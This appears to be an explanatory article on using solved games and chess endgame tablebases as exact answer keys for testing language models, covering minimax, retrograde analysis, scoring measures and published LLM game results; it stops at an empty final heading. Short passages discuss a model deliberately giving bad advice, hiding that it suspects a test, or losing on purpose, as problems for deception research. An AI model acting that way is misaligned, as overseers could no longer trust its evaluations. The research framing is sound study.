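# Solved and tractable games as ground-truth testbeds for language model alignment research

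## What a solved game is and why alignment researchers want one

A game is solved when proof or exhaustive computation has established how it ends if neither side makes a mistake. In Connect Four, for example, the first player can force a win. Researchers in AI alignment, which studies whether AI systems do what their makers intend, use solved games to test language models. They also use games like chess, which nobody has solved from the opening position but whose rules a computer can apply exactly.

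Alignment researchers want solved games because they provide a record of the truth that doesn't depend on the model. To show that a model is honest, that a change to its internals steered it as planned, or that it recognises a test as a test, a researcher has to compare the model's behaviour with a reference. In ordinary language tasks, the reference is usually a person's opinion, and sometimes no reference exists.

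### The missing record

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on general language models, whose training text covers many subjects. Researchers also train small networks of the same design only on the moves of one game, and results about these game-trained models may not hold for chatbots.

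The network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its prediction. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, describes this internal state as a long list of numbers "without a clear meaning". Anyone with access to the network can copy the activations or overwrite them while it runs, but working out what they represent is much harder.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a pair of models trained to turn Claude's activations into English descriptions and back again. Some descriptions made claims about the text Claude had just read, which the researchers could check, and some of these claims were false. For example, a description of a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Other descriptions suggested that Claude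 suspected a test and kept quiet about it. The researchers could not check these directly, because a model's beliefs are unobservable, so they relied on indirect evidence. The descriptions mentioned testing more often on test transcripts than on real user traffic, and less often after the team rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This is reasonable evidence that the descriptions reflect Claude's suspicions, but a measure that only reacted to artificial-sounding text would show the same pattern.

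Deception research has the same gap. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that properly testing a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and that the field lacks them. Tools for interpreting activations have a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses activations as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature has one meaning, but for ordinary text there is no list of the true features to compare them with. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses models trained on chess and Othello games, where researchers can compare features with facts about the board, such as whether a knight is on f3.

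Human opinion and a computed answer can also differ on the same question. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compares what people and general language models expect the payoff of a game to be, which is in effect a judgment of how fair the game is. It has human judgments for 121 games and, for 78 of them, estimates of the payoff under optimal play. These estimates are calculated, but they are not proved solutions. Instructions could bring one OpenAI model, o3, close to the optimal estimates, while a later one, GPT-5, was harder to push towards the judgments of human novices. A model can therefore match one set of answers well and the other badly, and a researcher who has only the human judgments cannot tell whether a model is evaluating games well or just imitating people.

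### Perfect play and solved values

Most of these games are two-player games of perfect information, in which the players take turns, both see the whole position, and chance plays no role. Chess, Othello and Connect Four qualify, but poker does not because the players hide their cards.

In such a game every position has a definite value, whether or not anyone has worked it out. Write +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, always from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is. A finished game has the value that the rules assign to it. For any other position p,

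v(p) = max −v(p′), taken over every position p′ that one legal move can reach.

The minus sign reflects that the turn passes to the opponent, whose win is the mover's loss. So a position is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. The maximum is the solved value, and perfect play means always choosing a move that attains it. Often several moves do, and all of them are optimal. A move can therefore keep a player's solved value or lower it, but never raise it, and the size of the drop is the move's value loss.

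People use "solved" for achievements of very different strength. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, sets out the usual three levels:

- **Ultra-weakly solved:** the value of the starting position is established, but nobody need have a strategy that achieves it. Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, is in this state on large square boards. Hex cannot end in a draw and an extra stone never hurts its owner, so if the second player had a winning strategy the first player could make any opening move and then borrow it. The first player must therefore have a win, and the argument gives no hint of how to play it.
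- **Weakly solved:** there is also a strategy that secures the value from the starting position. Takizawa's computation did this for Othello, which is a draw.
- **Strongly solved:** a value and a best move are available for every legal position. Connect Four on its standard board has reached this level.

The word "solved" covers both weak and strong solutions, and the difference matters for testing a language model. Takizawa's program never loses from the opening position. Proving this required only one adequate reply to each possible opponent move, so the computation could skip the other replies. Takizawa does not guarantee that the program exploits an opponent's blunders. A language model playing Othello will blunder early, and after that the proof may establish only that the other side has at least a draw and leave open whether it can force a win. Grading every move of a fallible player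 requires a strong solution, at least of the part of the game under study.

The full game of chess remains unsolved, but researchers have computed endgame tablebases, which store solved values for positions with up to seven pieces, counting both kings.

### Rules, solutions and engine opinions

In an experiment, "ground truth from chess" can mean any of three things. A simulator label is a fact that follows from the rules alone, such as what stands on a square or which moves are legal. A solved value comes from a proof or an exhaustive computation. An engine evaluation is a strong program's estimate, which is usually good but unproven.

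A small chess endgame shows the difference between them. White has a king on d5 and a pawn on e4, Black has only a king on f7, and it is White's turn. (Letters name the columns from left to right, and numbers name the rows from White's side.) White wins by getting the pawn to the far edge, where it becomes a queen, and Black draws by blocking or capturing it.

A few lines of code can use the rules to list the three pieces and their squares, the side to move, and White's seven legal moves: six with the king and one with the pawn. The king cannot move to e6 because that square is next to Black's king. The rules do not make any of these seven moves better than another.

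The tablebase value of the position is a win for White, but only one move preserves it, king to d6 (written Kd6). The other six moves lead to a draw. One of them, Ke5, looks natural because it puts the king in front of its pawn. Black answers Ke7, the kings face each other, and White has to step aside. If it were Black's turn in that same position, Black would have to step aside and White would win, so the value can depend on whose turn it is. The tablebase value does not measure difficulty. After Ke5, only one of Black's six legal replies draws, and a weak opponent could miss it, but the table records Ke5 as a draw like any other.

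Engines usually express their estimate in pawns. An engine that only counted material would put White one pawn ahead after any of the seven moves, so it could not tell them apart. A strong engine searches many moves ahead and would find Kd6 in a position with so few pieces. In positions with more pieces, its search stops before the end of the game and it has to rely on an estimate.

Othello offers some evidence about how far to trust such estimates. Takizawa used the engine Edax to assess nearly three million early positions for ten seconds each, then picked 2,587 whose predicted values, if correct, would together prove that the opening position is a draw. Exhaustive search with a modified version of Edax confirmed every prediction. That result is impressive, but it covers only a selected set of positions. Some positions that Edax had rated as clearly one-sided took a great deal of computation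 to settle, and Takizawa suspects large systematic errors in its quick evaluation, especially for positions unlikely to come up in real games. This is a concern for anyone who grades language models with an engine, because a weak player, or one that is losing on purpose, produces many unlikely positions.

Simulator labels do not have this weakness. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) trained networks on 10 million human chess games to output the complete state after every move. Each state has 75 labels, covering the 64 squares, the side to move, the castling rights and other bookkeeping, and an answer counts as exact only if all 75 are right. Because the rules fix the state after any legal sequence of moves, the labels are just as exact for games of random legal moves, which the paper also used for testing. Accuracy on human games largely levelled off once the networks reached about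 18 million parameters (their adjustable numbers). On random games cut to the same lengths, accuracy still differed between better and worse designs up to about 43 million parameters. Testing only on human games would have hidden those differences.

The rules can also help diagnose a mistake. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a network from scratch on up to 200,000 chess games. In their running example, the network is given the opening moves of a game and then the square f1, where White has a bishop, and must predict where the bishop moves. One measure accepts any of the five legal destinations, and a stricter one accepts only b5, the human player's choice. An answer of g1 would suggest that the network had failed to track which piece was on f1, since bishops do not move sideways. An answer of g2 would suggest that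 it had failed to track the white pawn there.

None of this required anyone to know who was winning, and neither did much of the best-known work in the area. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced the game-trained model Othello-GPT, needed only the rules and came out a year before *Othello is Solved*. Researchers need solved values when they make claims about the quality of play, such as that a model chose badly, gave harmful advice, or played below its ability.

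### Belief and intention

Suppose a general language model, asked to coach White in the endgame above, recommends Ke5. The move is legal and certainly throws away the win, but the model could give this same advice for different reasons. It may have the position right and misjudge it. It may have lost track of the board, for example by placing Black's king on g8 instead of f7. Ke5 would keep the win in that position. Or the model may have worked out that Kd6 wins and be deliberately steering White towards a draw, because someone told it to or because it is playing the part of a bad coach.

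Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which an observer who knows two can often predict the third. With an animal, the observer can reasonably guess that the desire comes from hunger or fear, so behaviour gives some access to belief. With a language model, the observer is often unsure of both belief and desire. Players of a game are supposed to want to win, but only by convention, and a model answering a prompt may not have adopted that desire.

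The board does make some explanations easier to test. A researcher can move Black's king to g8, ask again, and know which answers are now correct. The researcher can also have the model play the position. Smith and colleagues consider the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent to be an action that contradicts what the agent has asserted. Conversation rarely provides such evidence, because the model only talks. If a model plays Kd6 as White but recommends Ke5 when coaching someone else in the same position, the researcher has a record of the contradiction and can use the tablebase to check which move was right.

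Even so, the two prompts differ, and a different prompt can change what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. They interpreted this as a real change of belief rather than a lie. The coach and the player might likewise have different beliefs about the same board.

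## How the exact answers are computed

A program can find the solved value of a position by searching forwards through every way the game could continue, or by working backwards from finished positions. Forward search suits a single position. Working backwards gives values for a whole class of positions at once, and programmers use it to build chess endgame tablebases.

### Minimax

The rule v(p) = max −v(p′) already describes a forward search: to value a position, value every position one move later, and keep going until the game is over. Programmers call this version negamax. The better-known version, minimax, does the same work but keeps every value from the viewpoint of one player, whom textbooks call Max. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2025), in *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms*, define it by cases:

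- If the game is over at p, m(p) is the result for Max.
- If Max is to move, m(p) is the largest m(p′) among the positions one move later.
- If the opponent is to move, m(p) is the smallest m(p′).

In the tic-tac-toe position below, X is to move and takes the part of Max. The letters mark the three empty squares.

```
 A | O | B
---+---+---
 X | O | X
---+---+---
 O | X | C
```

O threatens to complete a diagonal at B. A win for X counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a win for O as −1.

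- Suppose X plays B. If O replies at A, X completes the right-hand column at C, for +1. If O replies at C, X fills A and nobody has a line, for 0. O chooses the smaller value, so B is worth 0.
- Suppose X plays A. If O replies at B, O wins, for −1. If O replies at C, X blocks at B and the game is drawn, for 0. The smaller value is −1.
- Suppose X plays C. If O replies at B, O wins, for −1. If O replies at A, X completes the column at B, for +1. The smaller value is again −1.

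X takes the largest of 0, −1 and −1, so the position is a draw and B is the only optimal move. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved that in any finite two-player game with no chance and no hidden information, either one side can force a win or both sides can avoid losing, as Garrido Merchán (2026) recounts in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*.

This small search visits 14 positions, including the one it starts from. From an empty board, a program that followed every sequence of moves would play out 255,168 complete games, according to *Generalised agent for solving higher board states of tic tac toe* (2022). The game has only 5,478 legal positions, because many orders of play lead to the same board. Solvers therefore keep a transposition table, which stores the values of positions they have already searched, and check it before searching a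 position.

### Alpha-beta pruning and weak solutions

Suppose a program has finished examining B in the position above and found that X can draw. It then examines A, trying O's reply at C first, which also leads to a draw. O can therefore hold X to a draw or worse after A, so A cannot improve on B. The program drops A without examining O's other reply, a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning.

The program still returns the right value and an optimal move. But it stopped before establishing that A loses, and showed only that X gets at most a draw from A. If a language model had played A, a researcher using this search as the answer key could not tell whether A was a blunder or a harmless alternative.

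An alpha-beta search keeps two numbers, α and β, and only values between them can still affect the decision. Wesselink and colleagues define a correct search as one that returns the true value if it lies strictly between α and β. Otherwise, the search need only return a bound on the correct side.

Bounds are also enough for a weak solution. To prove that a player can secure a draw, a program needs one adequate move for that player in each position and an answer to every reply. To prove that the player cannot get more, it needs every move by that player and one adequate reply to each. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, works out the size of the two proofs combined. If players have w moves at every turn and the game lasts d turns, the full tree has w^d final positions, and the proof needs only

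w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

of them, where the brackets round d/2 up and down. With ten moves per turn and six turns, that is 1,999 final positions instead of a million. The two proofs contain a strategy for each player, which is what a weak solution requires.

Alpha-beta achieves this saving only if it tries the best move first. With the worst ordering, it examines the whole tree. Good programs run a shallow search, remember its best moves and try those first in the deeper search. *Learning to Play* reports that strong programs try the best move first in more than 90% of positions.

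A weak solution can be short enough for a person to check. Mhalla and Prost (2018), in *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved*, gave such a proof that a 5×5 version of chess with roughly 9 × 10^18 legal positions is a draw. They used an adapted version of the chess engine Stockfish to find the main lines and to deal with moves they considered unreasonable, and they judged some final positions by eye, so the proof is less mechanical than an exhaustive computation. They also found that Stockfish rated some equal positions as high as +6, an advantage of about six pawns. A researcher who used those ratings to grade a model would have recorded large mistakes where there were none.

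Bugs are another risk. Wesselink and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to examine two published versions of alpha-beta with a transposition table. They proved that the version on Wikipedia meets their definition of correctness and found a counterexample for the other. Both versions stop at a fixed depth, as chess engines do, and the difficulty comes from reusing results computed at different depths. A solver that always searches to the end of the game avoids this difficulty, and other researchers had already verified a version without a depth limit.

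Forward search can also give a strong solution without a stored table if it is fast enough to run again for each position. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) does this for Collapsi, a small two-player game with a board dealt anew each game. The solver takes about 0.4 milliseconds to decide whether the player to move is winning and find the best move, even after earlier mistakes. To grade a model's choice, a researcher can run the solver on the position after each legal move, which gives every move an exact value instead of a bound.

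### Retrograde analysis

In chess, players can shuffle their pieces and return to an earlier position, so a naive forward search might never finish. Retrograde analysis avoids the problem by starting from checkmate:

1. List every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. Mark each checkmate as a loss for the side to move.
2. Mark a position as a win if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
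3. Mark a position as a loss if it has legal moves and all of them lead to positions that are won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. Every position still unmarked is a draw.

For example, if White's king is on g6, White's queen is on g7 and Black's king is on h8, Black is in checkmate, so step 1 marks the position as a loss. If the queen is on a7 instead and it is White's turn, White can play the queen to g7, so step 2 marks the position as a win. If the queen is on a7, Black's king is on g8 and it is Black's turn, Black can move only to f8 or h8. White mates immediately after either move, so step 3 marks the position as a loss. If the program works in strict rounds, the round in which it marks a position also gives the number of moves to mate.

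Captures and promotions lead to positions with different pieces, so the program has to build the tables for those positions first. Before it can solve king and pawn against king, it needs the tables for a king with a queen, rook, bishop or knight against a king, because the pawn can become any of these.

The method is simple enough for researchers to build their own answer keys. Garrido Merchán did so for two chess endgames, to ensure that the key shared no code or data with the neural networks under test. To check the program for errors, Garrido Merchán compared its position counts with an independent computation, and its longest forced mate with a figure from a 1970 doctoral thesis.

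### Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four

Tic-tac-toe is small enough that a laptop can value all 5,478 positions by plain minimax. Counting rotations and reflections as the same position reduces the total to 765. The game is a draw with perfect play, though apparently nobody has found a neat proof. The only proofs the logician Joel David Hamkins knows work through the cases exhaustively (Hamkins (2025), in *Tic tac toe and variants*).

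Connect Four's standard board, with seven columns and six rows, has about 4.5 trillion legal positions, a published count that Takizawa (2026) uses in *Semi-Strongly Solved*. James Allen and Victor Allis independently showed in 1988 that the first player wins. John Tromp later stored the value of every position eight plies into the game, where a ply is one player's move. A computer can solve later positions in seconds, so this was already a strong solution in practice. In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) produced a table that covers every legal position directly.

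Böck's table takes 89.6 GB, whereas a plain list with two bits per position would take over a terabyte. The table is smaller because it stores sets of positions as binary decision diagrams. A binary decision diagram is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the board. To look up a position, a program follows the branch that matches each answer until it reaches "in the set" or "not in the set". Where two branches continue identically, the diagram stores the shared part only once. The program can also combine whole sets in one operation, for example to find the positions that are in one set but not another.

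The choice of questions greatly affected how much memory the computation needed. Earlier work by Stefan Edelkamp and Peter Kissmann used two questions per cell and one for the side to move, 85 in all. Böck's encoding needs only 50. It adds a row to the board and uses one question per cell. In each column, the highest "yes" marks the lowest empty cell, and the answers below it show whose discs are there. With the older encoding, the computation did not fit in 128 GB of memory.

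The computation has a forward pass and a backward pass. The forward pass starts with the empty board, S₀, and builds the set of positions that can occur after each ply:

Sᵢ₊₁ = all positions one legal move away from an unfinished position in Sᵢ.

The board is full after 42 plies. The backward pass begins there and sorts each set into wins, draws and losses for the player to move:

- Winᵢ = unfinished positions in Sᵢ with a move into Lossᵢ₊₁.
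- Drawᵢ = other unfinished positions in Sᵢ with a move into Drawᵢ₊₁.
- Lossᵢ = the remaining unfinished positions, plus those in which the opponent has just connected four.

Böck applied retrograde analysis to whole sets of positions, which took 47 hours on a single processor core. The draws did not need to be stored, since any legal position outside the sets of wins and losses must be a draw.

The table gives the result of a position but not the number of moves needed to reach it, so Böck added an alpha-beta search. The search confirmed in 9.2 seconds that the first player wins in 41 plies by starting in the centre column. Against the best defence, the winning disc is the second-last one that fits on the board. A model playing first therefore has to preserve the win through 21 moves, which gives it many chances to make a mistake.

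### Othello and semi-strong solutions

8×8 Othello has an estimated 10^28 positions, far too many for a table of this kind. The proof that the game is a draw uses 2,587 early positions, each with 50 empty squares. Takizawa settled each one by reducing it to positions with 36 empty squares.

A program used quick estimates from Edax to choose a set of positions with 36 empty squares that would settle the earlier position if the estimates were right. Edax then solved the chosen positions by searching to the end of the game. Where an exact result contradicted an estimate, the program substituted the exact result and chose again, until every position the proof relied on had been solved. A bad estimate could therefore waste computing time but could not make the proof wrong. Edax solved 1,505,367,525 positions and searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions to do so.

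Takizawa's perfect player looks up its moves while more than 36 squares are empty, then has Edax solve the rest of the game as it plays. From 36 empty squares onwards, Edax can solve any position, however badly either side has played. The average position in the proof required about a billion search steps, or roughly half a minute on one 3 GHz core at the speed Takizawa reports, but some close positions take far longer. Earlier in the game, the stored results cover only the moves that the proof needed, so the exact value after a blunder may be missing. Even for solved positions, the search usually established only who wins, because finding the exact margin would have taken more computation.

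Takizawa defines a semi-strong solution, which is stronger than a weak solution but weaker than a strong one. It covers every position that can arise when one player, either the first or the second, always makes an optimal move and the other may play anything. A fixed rule decides which move the optimal player makes when several are equally good. The solution must give the exact value of each of these positions and the optimal player's moves.

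This works well for a common experiment in which a language model plays from the opening position against the perfect program. Every position that arises has a known exact value, however many mistakes the model makes, and so does every position the model could have reached with a different move. The researcher can therefore compute the value loss of each choice. The guarantee does not extend to games between two models or to positions that a researcher sets up by hand. It can also fail if the perfect player chooses an equally good move other than the one the fixed rule selects.

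In an idealised game with b moves at each of d turns and perfect move ordering, the search for a semi-strong solution grows in proportion to d·b^(d/2) at most. A weak solution grows as b^(d/2) and a full listing of the tree as b^d, so exact answers to the opponent's mistakes add only a factor of d. Takizawa's measurements are less tidy but point the same way:

- In Connect Four, the semi-strong solution and its proof involve 499,443,974 positions, about 5 times as many as a weak solution and 9,074 times fewer than the full game. Takizawa used Böck's finished table to order the moves, so these figures show how much a solution has to cover and leave out the work of finding it.
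- In Othello on a 6×6 board, the main search visited about 43 billion positions, 32 times as many as the weak solution. The finished table keeps 97 million of them. An attempt to list every legal position passed 4.4 trillion before storage ran out, with only 25 discs on the board.

The 6×6 table can be downloaded. An earlier project reported a strong solution of 6×6 Othello, but Takizawa found no released data from it. When Takizawa announced the weak solution of the standard 8×8 board, a semi-strong solution was still future work. The newer results cover only the 6×6 board.

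### Chess endgames

The Syzygy chess tablebases, which are complete for up to seven pieces, cover 423,836,835,667,331 seven-piece positions in 18.4 TB, or about 0.35 bits per position. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof reports that Bojun Guo generated the seven-piece tables in five months with software by Ronald de Man. The free chess site Lichess shows the result of every legal move in these positions on its analysis board and offers the same information to programs.

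Syzygy has one set of files for results and another for distances. The distances matter in chess because a player can stay in a winning position indefinitely without delivering checkmate. With a king and queen against a king, White could move the queen back and forth between safe squares, and each move would preserve the win. A researcher who grades a chess model only on win, draw or loss could give a perfect score to a model that makes no progress toward checkmate. This problem doesn't arise in Connect Four, where every move fills a cell and so the game must end.

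Lichess' *Op1* describes three measures of distance:

- Distance to mate counts the moves until checkmate.
- Distance to conversion counts the moves until checkmate, a winning capture or a winning promotion.
- Distance to zeroing counts the moves until checkmate, a winning capture or a winning pawn move.

The name "zeroing" comes from the fifty-move rule. A player can claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and either event resets the count to zero. Syzygy uses distance to zeroing because it is the only one of these measures that reliably preserves a win under the rule. However, the top-ranked move can look odd, such as an early pawn push just to reset the count when a human player would improve the king first. A researcher who accepts only the top-ranked move would mark the king move as an error even when it keeps the win.

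The fifty-move rule can also change the solved value. In the longest seven-piece ending, Black can hold out for 1,034 plies before White makes a winning capture. White can force a win if the players ignore the rule, but under the rule Black can claim a draw after 100 plies. In less extreme positions, the value depends on how many plies have passed since the last capture or pawn move. If White needs 60 plies to reach the next winning capture or pawn move against the best defence, White wins when the count is zero, but Black can claim a draw first when the count is already 50. A board diagram does not show this count, so a researcher has to specify it before the position has a definite value.

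Eight-piece chess endings are much harder to solve than seven-piece ones. There are about 3.8 × 10^16 legal eight-piece positions, nearly a hundred times as many as with seven. Promoting a pawn also turns one ending into another, so a program must first solve every ending that promotions can lead to. For king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn, that means 175 other eight-piece endings. Considering only promotions to a queen would reduce that to 8, but would give some positions the wrong value.

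Marc Bourzutschky avoided most of this work by choosing positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn on the same file block each other's path to promotion. Neither can promote without a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position with a known value. If another pawn promotes, the blocked pair remains, so the new position is still in the set. The program can therefore solve these positions without the other eight-piece tables.

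The resulting tables occupy 63 TiB and have been available on Lichess since 2025. They contain only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games, since most games begin with eight such pairs and often keep at least one. They leave out endings in which one side has just a king and a pawn. They also use distance to conversion, which ignores ordinary pawn moves, so a listed win may be a draw under the fifty-move rule. Lichess does not expect a complete eight-piece set soon.

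These tables can settle questions that occupied experts for decades. In the ninth game of their 1984 world championship match, Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov reached an ending in which Black's only drawing move was a bishop retreat to the corner. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this conclusively, and a table lookup now confirms it.

| Game | Level of solution | Storage or time | What a researcher can ask |
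|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Strong; draw | 5,478 positions | The value of any position and every optimal move |
| Connect Four, 7×6 | Strong; first player wins | 89.6 GB; 47 hours on one core | The value of any legal position and every move in it; the fastest win, with an added search |
| Othello, 6×6 | Semi-strong, with public data | 138.4 GB download | Exact values in games from the opening where one side follows the stored perfect strategy |
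| Othello, 8×8 | Weak; draw | About 1.5 billion solved positions with 36 empty squares | A strategy that never loses from the opening; the value of late positions, by running Edax |
| Chess, up to 7 pieces | Strong for these endings, without castling | 18.4 TB for the seven-piece set | The value of every move, with or without the fifty-move rule, and the distance to zeroing |
| Chess, 8 pieces with a blocked pawn pair | Strong for most such endings, ignoring the fifty-move rule | 63 TiB | The value of every move and the distance to conversion |
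| Chess from the opening | Unsolved | None | Legal moves and board facts from the rules; otherwise an engine's estimate |

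## Scoring a model's moves against perfect play

A researcher with a complete table of solved values can assign an exact value to every move a model makes. A single game produces dozens of values, which the researcher has to reduce to a score. Four scores are common, and a weak player can do well on any of them under some conditions.

### Four measures

- The legal-move share is the fraction of the model's moves that the rules allow.
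- The optimal-move rate is the fraction of moves that keep the solved value. It requires a solution that covers every position the model reaches.
- The average value loss also takes account of how bad the mistakes are. If a move leads from position p to position p′, its value loss is v(p) + v(p′), because v(p′) is the value from the opponent's viewpoint. Turning a win into a draw costs 1, and turning a win into a loss costs 2.
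- The win rate against a fixed opponent needs only the rules and someone to play against.

The share of a model's moves that are legal doesn't measure their quality, since a player that chooses among the legal moves at random scores 100%. It also depends on how much help the model gets. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) gave general language models 1,000 chess positions and asked for a move in each. The small model Qwen3-8B made a legal move 9.8% of the time without a list of legal moves and 96.2% of the time when the prompt included one. Even with the list, only 13.4% of its moves were among the three that the engine Stockfish rated highest, compared with 14.8% for a random player.

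The optimal-move rate and the average value loss both overstate how well a model plays when they include lost positions, because no move there can make the result worse. Suppose a model blunders into a lost position on its first move and then makes nineteen more moves against a perfect opponent. All nineteen count as optimal, so its optimal-move rate is 95% even though its first move lost the game.

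A model's win rate depends on its opponent's mistakes as well as its own. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) ranked over 50 general models by their play against an opponent that moves at random. This can separate models that struggle to finish a game from those that can finish one, but strong models beat a random opponent too easily. The paper therefore estimated ratings for the best models from games against an engine with adjustable strength.

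### What a random player would score

The chance baseline for a position is the number of optimal moves divided by the number of legal moves. In tic-tac-toe all nine opening moves keep the draw, so a random player scores 100% on an empty board. The second player's first reply is harder:

- After a corner opening, only the centre holds the draw, which is 1 reply in 8.
- After a centre opening, the four corners hold it, which is 4 in 8.
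- After an edge opening, the centre, the two neighbouring corners and the opposite edge hold it, which is also 4 in 8.

The mix of positions in a test can therefore make a weak player look strong. A random player scores 82.5% on average on a test of 80 empty boards and 20 replies to a corner opening, but only 30% on a test of 20 empty boards and 80 replies.

A researcher can correct for this by rescaling the score. If s is the model's optimal-move rate and c is the average baseline over the same positions, then

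corrected score = (s − c) / (1 − c),

which is 0 for a random player and 1 for a perfect one. A raw score of 90% becomes 0.43 on the first test and 0.86 on the second. The correction does not make a narrow test broad, however. A player whose only rule is to take the centre when it is free gets a perfect score on both tests.

### Tic-tac-toe, Nim and Connect Four

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) measured how well nine general language models play three solved games. It scored moves in tic-tac-toe and Nim against a full minimax solution, leaving out positions where every legal move is optimal. Each model played 100 games against each opponent and moved first in half of them. One opponent played perfectly, choosing at random between equally good moves. In tic-tac-toe, a random first reply to this opponent's opening would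 preserve the draw one time in three.

These are the tic-tac-toe results against the perfect opponent, with each model reasoning at high effort where its provider offers that setting:

| Model | Optimal-move rate | Draws | Losses | Games ended by an invalid move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 76 | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 84 | 16 | 0 |
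| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

All nine models play far better than chance, but the percentages make the weaker ones look better than they are. A single mistake loses the game against this opponent, and judging by the figures, each game has only about two scored decisions. So even though children learn to draw this game every time, GPT-5 nano's score of 88% means it failed to draw about a quarter of its games.

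Nim starts with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 stones. Players take turns removing any number of stones from one pile, and in this version whoever takes the last stone loses. The second player can force a win. For example, if the first player removes the single stone, 3 of the 15 possible replies preserve the second player's forced win. Several models made no mistakes, and GPT-5 nano had the lowest optimal-move rate, at 95.5%. Rada and Lisý suggest Nim is easier for the models because a short formula gives the right move.

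Solved values also don't measure how hard a move is to answer, which may explain a difference in the Nim results. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each won 50 of their 100 games against the perfect opponent, the most any player could win. Against a fallible opponent, GPT-5.4 won 86 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won all 100. Every move from a lost position has the same solved value, but some are harder to answer, and Gemini may have been better at choosing them. Alternatively, GPT-5.4 may have made mistakes in positions that never arose against the perfect opponent. Scoring each move in the games against the fallible opponent would settle the question.

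Rada and Lisý reported only win rates and game lengths for Connect Four because they considered exact values too hard to compute, although a full table of them already existed. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each won all ten games against a random opponent. Each also played ten games against Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates a position's value by playing many random games from it, and won none. Those games lasted about ten moves on average. With ten games, a model's true win rate against the tree search could still be as high as 28%.

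Rada and Lisý conclude that the models already go wrong in the opening. That is plausible, but the table would give a more precise answer. In half the games the model moved second, so the search program began with a forced win and the model could have lost without making a mistake by solved value. In the other half the model began with the forced win and gave it up, but the win rate does not show at which move.

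The study mainly tested whether memory helps. The researchers gave GPT-5 nano a store of its earlier tic-tac-toe moves. After each game the model reviewed every move, so that a sound move in a lost game could still count as a good example. After every 20 games it condensed these reviews into general rules. Over ten runs, its draw rate against the perfect opponent reached 86.8%, compared with 81.8% for a simpler memory that labelled every move by the game's final result. The gain is modest, and the study tested only one model on one small game.

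At the same reasoning effort, the model's optimal-move rate was 97.0% with the full memory system and 84.3% without memory, but the two figures are probably not comparable. A 3% error rate combined with 13% of games not drawn implies more than four scored moves per game, about twice as many as for the 84.3% figure. The 97.0% figure probably includes positions where every move is optimal or leaves out invalid moves, either of which would inflate it.

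### A chess engine against the tablebases

Chess programmers faced the same measurement problem before language models could play. In *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), Haque, Wei and Müller tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on a neural network trained on games. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses both outputs to look ahead. They checked moves against endgame tablebases, which fully solve the positions they cover. They tested every distinct position in nine types of ending with three or four pieces, except those where every move leads to the same result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it worsened the solved value, so a slow win counted as correct.

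They compared an early version of the network with a strong one, and ran each with and without search. In endings with a king and pawn on each side, there were 4.7 million positions:

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 search steps |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 474,896 | 41,763 |
| Strong | 20,884 | 423 |

The early network chose bad moves in 10% of positions, while the strong network with search did so in about 1 in 11,000. This design separates the effects of training and search, which a win rate would combine. Training improved the moves the network suggested without search, and search corrected most of the remaining errors.

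Averages still obscured some weaknesses. In queen-versus-rook endings, the strong network without search made mistakes in 2% of the drawn positions but only 0.15% of the won ones, and draws made up only 3.4% of the positions tested.

A small search could also lead the engine to a worse move. In one position, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Without search, the network slightly preferred moving the pawn to d4, which wins. With up to 1,600 search steps, the engine chose a king move that only draws, because the network overestimated the resulting position. With 2,700 or more steps, it chose the pawn move again. More search helps only if the estimates that guide it are good enough or the search is deep enough to overcome their errors.

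### Judging who should win

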